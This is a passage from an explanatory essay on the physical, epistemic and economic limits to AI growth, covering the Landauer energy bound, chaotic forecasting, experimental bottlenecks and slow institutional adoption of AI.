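This limit covers only conventional silicon, so it would end only one method. Ho and colleagues leave out chips that compute with light, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible computers, which recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. None of these is close to replacing ordinary AI chips. As with airspeed after 1976, a successor may be possible without anyone building it at a reasonable price.

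A more basic limit applies to any machine that erases information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

(Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is the value without the factor of ln 2.)

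An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the Landauer minimum for one bit. An operation involves many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that. Ho and colleagues estimate that the simplest circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers switches about 30 transistors. If each switch used only the Landauer minimum, one joule would power 1.2 × 10¹⁹ multiplications. That is about 2,500 times their estimate for the best silicon chip and half a million times the H100's efficiency after the same adjustment for 4-bit numbers.

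No practical chip would get that far, because a bit held with so little energy would flip at random. Storing it reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much. Cooling the chip doesn't help, because the Carnot limit means that even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the colder chip saved. Landauer's minimum holds for ordinary computers because they erase information. Reversible computers avoid doing so and could in principle use less energy.

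Even if AI becomes more efficient, the amount of available energy could limit its growth. Ord notes that the solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume that a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Cubic growth never stops, but its rate after t years is 3/t, or 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. If AI needed more energy and matter to grow, its growth would eventually become very slow, however intelligent it was.

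### What intelligence can't do

Some problems stay hard for any reasoner. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast soon becomes useless unless the starting measurements are almost perfect. If an error e₀ doubles every d days, the time until it reaches a size e that ruins the forecast is

t = d × log₂(e/e₀)

Errors in weather forecasts grow roughly exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by 6.6 days, and measurements a million times as accurate extend it by 40 days. The smallest disturbances in real weather grow faster than that, so the actual gain would be even smaller. A superintelligent forecaster would need better instruments as much as better reasoning, and still could not predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

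Ord gives other examples. Even an ideal reasoner can lose a game that starts from a bad enough position. It can also fail to predict other agents, who may be reasoning about its predictions. And it has to run experiments, because many facts about the world can't be worked out from what is already known.

Experiments are probably the most important of these limits. Faster computers don't make cells divide or chemicals react any faster. Genewein and colleagues argue that this could hold AI's growth to the pace of experimental science in fields where researchers can't simulate the systems they study, such as new organisms, accurately enough. Better reasoning would help researchers choose more informative experiments and run more of them at once, but it would not make a two-year study finish in a week. Any part of the work that can't speed up eventually limits the pace of the whole, as human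 labor does in partly automated research.

Theoretical limits often matter less than they seem to. No computer will play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching far too many positions, but chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades. Good approximations are enough for most purposes. Mathematics and software also need few physical experiments, so limits on experimentation would affect AI least where it is already strongest. Such limits cap what intelligence can achieve in particular fields, but they give no reason to think the cap is near human level.

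### Capable AI and a slow economy

AI could keep improving for years while its effects arrive slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. Two of them had earlier argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained ordinary technologies under human control.

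Medicine is the main example Kapoor and colleagues use. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years, partly because of regulation and partly because of the risks to patients. Slow adoption depends partly on decisions that people can change, and Kapoor and colleagues want to know which parts of drug testing could safely go faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

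One reply is that AI agents may require less reorganization than earlier technologies did. Factory owners got the full benefit of electric motors only after redesigning their factories. An AI agent can read the same documents and use the same software as an employee, so a company can give it work without rebuilding anything. Genewein and colleagues mention an example from programming, in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

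Existing companies might not have to change if new ones replace them. Genewein and colleagues consider companies made up entirely of AI agents, which could grow by starting more copies and would need fewer layers of management because one agent could communicate with all the others. Such a company would have no old habits to overcome, but it would still need customers, permits and someone a court could hold responsible. This argument is therefore convincing for software and other work that people do entirely on computers, but much less so for medicine, construction or government, where the delays come from physical processes and from other people's right to refuse.

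Slow adoption could also slow AI itself. Companies buy chips with revenue from customers, or with loans that depend on that revenue. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, and plans its spending accordingly. If hospitals, banks and governments take ten years to work out how to use AI, the revenue will come late and investors may not wait for it. If agents fit easily into existing work, higher revenue could keep investment growing for several more years, though still not at 2.5-fold a year.
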